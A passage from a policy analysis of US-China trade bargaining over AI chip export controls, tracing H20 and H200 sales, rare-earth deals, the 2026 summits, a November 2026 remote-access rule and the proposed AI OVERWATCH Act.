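That is two concessions if q is 50 percent and five if it is 80 percent. A small concession that is sensible once can therefore do a lot of harm if it is repeated.

### What each side gave

| Episode | From Washington | From Beijing | Link to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| London deal, June 2025 | End of new export curbs, H20 licenses | Rare-earth licenses | Documented, but officials disagreed |
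| South Korea, October 2025 | Lower tariffs, pause of a blacklist rule | Pause of new rare-earth controls, soybean purchases | No published term |
| H200 announcement, December 2025 | H200 sales with a 25 percent charge | Nothing announced | Inferred from timing |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Joint bodies on trade and investment | The same | No published term |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Longer truce, tariff talks | The same | No published term |
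| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Promise of an action plan for stable relations | The same | New chip rule took effect that day |

#### Rare earths and the H20

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, after President Trump announced global tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths that are refined almost entirely in China. On April 9, Washington raised its tariffs on China to 125 percent and sent Nvidia the letter that stopped H20 sales to China. A first round of talks in Geneva led to lower tariffs, but each government soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. Rhodium Group reports that China held back rare-earth licenses after the Commerce Department warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

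Washington then looked for something to trade. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the United States restricted exports of chip design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended existing licenses for machine tools and aviation equipment. The think tank calls the measures on both sides "merely bargaining chips". In June, China agreed to issue rare-earth licenses, while the United States agreed to lift its new curbs and allow licensed H20 exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington would lift its countermeasures only once rare-earth shipments began, as Fortune (2025) reported that month.

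Lutnick told CNBC in July that resuming H20 sales had been part of "the magnets deal", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). Rhodium Group points out that this contradicted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had assured senators in June that Washington would not trade chips for minerals. CSIS's account of the terms supports Lutnick. Administration officials also claimed they had always intended the H20 ban as a bargaining chip, but Rhodium Group notes that they never said so before July. Whatever they originally intended, Beijing saw a ban on an AI chip end as part of a minerals deal, as the first step of the argument requires.

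The London deal also supports the reply, because Washington got rare-earth licenses in exchange for allowing sales of a weak chip, the H20, and lifting some curbs it had only just imposed. But the deal doesn't show that Beijing wanted the H20 much, since Chinese officials soon told companies not to buy it.

#### The South Korea meeting

In the fall of 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. On October 9, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, which also covered foreign-made products containing Chinese materials. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, about three weeks later.

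According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the resulting deal commits China to suspending the October controls and buying at least 25 million tons of American soybeans a year. The United States promised to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a law firm's client alert, says BIS suspended the rule "in return for" China's delay.

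This episode is the best evidence for critics of bargaining. Washington introduced a security rule, Beijing responded with pressure over minerals, and Washington shelved the rule within weeks. The two leaders had also discussed chips, but the fact sheet does not mention AI chips, and neither government published any commitment on them.

The White House was too optimistic when it said the deal would amount to the "de facto removal" of the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. In November 2026, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases.

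#### The H200 announcement

Trump announced the H200 decision about six weeks after the Busan meeting. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that Washington got little in return, and that fear of trade disruption had reshaped US strategy. Kozlowskyj (2026) similarly argues in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* that China's hold over minerals pushed the United States to soften its position.

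Both infer a motive from the timing and from America's dependence on Chinese minerals. The administration had other reasons, including Nvidia's lobbying and the theory that sales would hold back Huawei. Lutnick had said in July that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Beijing also kept most of the H200s out, which would be strange if it had pressed hard for them. Trump may have allowed the sales to preserve the truce, but he received no public commitment in exchange.

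#### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May and hosted Xi in Washington in September. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the meetings produced joint bodies on trade and investment, a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of each country's goods, and better communication about AI risks. Ng lists no promise about chips, which fits Greer's statement that chip controls were not a major topic at the May meeting.

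The Busan truce was due to end on November 10, 2026. Bessent announced in September that the two governments had extended it to January 10, 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

Smaller disputes continued during the truce. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August China responded to a series of US restrictions by tightening export controls on drones, opening a security review of imported printers and copiers, and adding six American entities to a countermeasures list.

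### Has Beijing gained chips or restraint?

Beijing restricted mineral exports in response to chip controls before Washington offered it any chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Most observers saw the ban as retaliation for President Biden's expanded chip controls. Beijing was therefore using this tactic before the H20 deal, though the deal may have convinced it that the tactic works. Beijing's broader export controls of October 2025 are consistent with that.

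Beijing seems to have used its leverage mainly to discourage new American controls. RANE (2025), a risk intelligence company, cites a Financial Times report that BIS had been told for months to avoid tough new restrictions on China while the administration sought a meeting with Xi. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that Sam Winter-Levy, an AI and security researcher, said at a CNAS event that he was unsure when Washington would commit to stricter limits on chipmaking tools, because export controls might be part of a trade deal. Washington's restraint could matter more than H200 sales, since tools and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make.

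Restraint is also hard to measure, because a rule that officials never issue leaves little public record. BIS might have delayed some measures even without talks with Beijing, because of industry lobbying or disagreements within the administration.

### The November 2026 rule

Easing does not appear to have left Washington unable to tighten its controls during talks. BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

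Beijing treated the rule as a breach, much as critics of bargaining would expect. Its Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman made a similar complaint, reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific promise that the rule had broken, and the published results of the earlier summits include no promise about chips. But Beijing had made a similar accusation after the Geneva talks, before Washington agreed to allow any chip sales, so easing can't be the only reason it treats new controls as breaches.

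The meeting went ahead, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another foreign leader, according to Ng. Chinese officials did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls in their account of the talks. According to China Money Network, Trump appeared to treat limits on the most advanced chips as separate from continued sales of weaker ones. That would leave chips like the H200 open to bargaining.

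#### What happened to critical minerals?

On November 9, a week before the rule, China extended its waivers for certain critical minerals and related technologies to January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China also kept several other measures on hold, including an additional 24 percent tariff on American goods and restrictions on some American companies.

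The first real test of Beijing's threat came on November 24. China's suspension of its 2024 export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was about to expire, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, the Commerce Ministry extended it from November 28 to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ministry kept the ban on exports to US military users.

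The new suspension lasts two months, while the previous one lasted a year. The shorter term probably wasn't a punishment for the chip rule, because the two governments had already chosen two months when they extended the truce in September. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund also told VOA that she thinks the date was meant to roughly match the end of the truce (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, republished by Alaska Native News, 2026).

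#### Why did Beijing hold back?

According to China Money Network, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blame divisions within the Trump administration for the latest curbs. That gives them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump himself. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters, in a story AsiaOne republished, that Beijing had learned not to fulfill all its promises at once. If it supplies rare earths and buys farm goods gradually, it can slow down when Washington becomes tougher, without announcing retaliation.

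The calendar also gave Beijing little reason to act in November:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| January 10, 2027 | Truce expires |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments on the chip rule close |
| January 27, 2027 | Suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expires |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers already serving large Chinese customers need licenses |

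Beijing therefore can seek changes to the rule, or generous licensing, before many Chinese companies lose their overseas chips. If Washington softens the rule in return for minerals or a longer truce, that will be strong evidence that its controls are negotiable. If it keeps the rule and Beijing extends the truce anyway, the argument that Washington lost its freedom to act by easing controls will look much weaker.

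If Beijing retaliates in January, the reason may be tariffs rather than chips. Alaska Native News reports that on November 25 Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on China. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who thought the two sides might negotiate right up to the deadline.

### Allies and matching controls

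The United States needs allied help mainly with restricting chipmaking tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments ask their toolmakers to give up sales to China for the sake of a shared security policy. If the United States might ease its own export limits in exchange for minerals, those governments have reason to fear that their toolmakers will lose those sales without any security benefit.

After the H20 decision, Kaushik, a former science policy official, warned that imposing controls and then withdrawing them in trade talks "undermines our credibility" with allies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025). Kozlowskyj made a similar point about the H200 and included South Korea among the allies affected. Both were making predictions, and neither reported that an ally had loosened its rules.

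Washington can also force some cooperation through the foreign direct product rule. In 2025 BIS had a draft measure to apply the rule to Dutch and Japanese companies that service advanced Chinese chip factories, according to Rhodium Group. Forcing allies to comply may work for a while, but each attempt is likely to reduce their goodwill further, especially if Washington grants exceptions to its own companies.

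### Companies planning for changing rules

Suspended rules are a particular problem for exporters because they can return with little notice. BIS set the Affiliates Rule to come back automatically on November 10, 2026, unless it issued another rule. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* advised companies to spend the intervening year preparing, which meant tracing who owned their customers even though the rule might never apply. The September extension of the truce presumably gave them two more months. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) called the resulting clarity "important but short-lived".

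The H20 ban was even harder to plan around. BIS imposed it through a letter to Nvidia and, as of July 2025, had not published a rule for it. Rhodium Group thought this could let the White House loosen or tighten licensing as talks required. That flexibility helps negotiators, but a company deciding whether to build a product for China can't know how long it will be able to sell it.

### What does the 25 percent charge signal?

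Taking a share of the revenue suggests that the government finds the sales acceptable at the right price. Bessent encouraged that view in August 2025, when he called the 15 percent agreement on the H20 and AMD's chips a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it to other industries. Four months later, Trump set the charge for the H200 at 25 percent. RANE notes that critics expected companies in other sectors to seek similar deals. CSIS's *Export Controls* lists the H200 charge among the uses of chip controls that don't serve national security.

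The charge achieves little as a bargaining tool, because Nvidia or its customers pay it and the Chinese government gives up nothing. It hasn't raised much money either. If it applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion in chips that Nvidia sold to China in its best quarter, it brought in about $600 million. The administration can defend the charge as a way to discourage sales and share the profits with taxpayers, but charging for access makes it harder to persuade Beijing or allies that the chip limits are purely about security.

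### Taking chips out of bargaining: the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would move some decisions about chip sales from the president to Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, six days after BIS loosened its policy on the H200. Crosley (2026), in *The H200 Paradox*, describes the main provisions of that version:

- a ban of at least two years on selling Blackwell-class chips to China
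- a 30-day period for Congress to review any later license, and to block it by joint resolution
- cancellation of existing licenses for AI chips going to China and other designated adversaries
- a temporary denial of all such licenses until the administration submits a national security strategy on AI exports

A ban written into law would be much harder to trade away than a BIS policy. Trump could tell Xi that he has no power to approve Blackwells, so Beijing would gain little by pressing him for them. But he would also lose a concession he might want to offer in an emergency, such as a complete Chinese cutoff of rare earths. For now that loss would matter little, since he has not offered Blackwells to China.

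The review power is weaker because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Congress would therefore struggle to block a license that the president had already agreed to in a deal. The 30-day delay would still expose such deals to public debate before any chips shipped.

The bill's chances improved during the year. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval party leaders needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the final package. By then, the Blackwell ban had been changed to last at least 18 months. Like the Chip Security Act, the bill then went into the House's defense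 bill but had not yet become law.

If Congress passes an 18-month ban in December, the ban could expire in mid-2028, and Beijing could then start pressing for Blackwells again. The act also wouldn't stop a president from delaying new controls or softening the remote-access rule to protect a truce. The Affiliates Rule, the one control that Washington clearly suspended in exchange for minerals, had nothing to do with licenses for particular chips, so a veto over those licenses would not have prevented the suspension.
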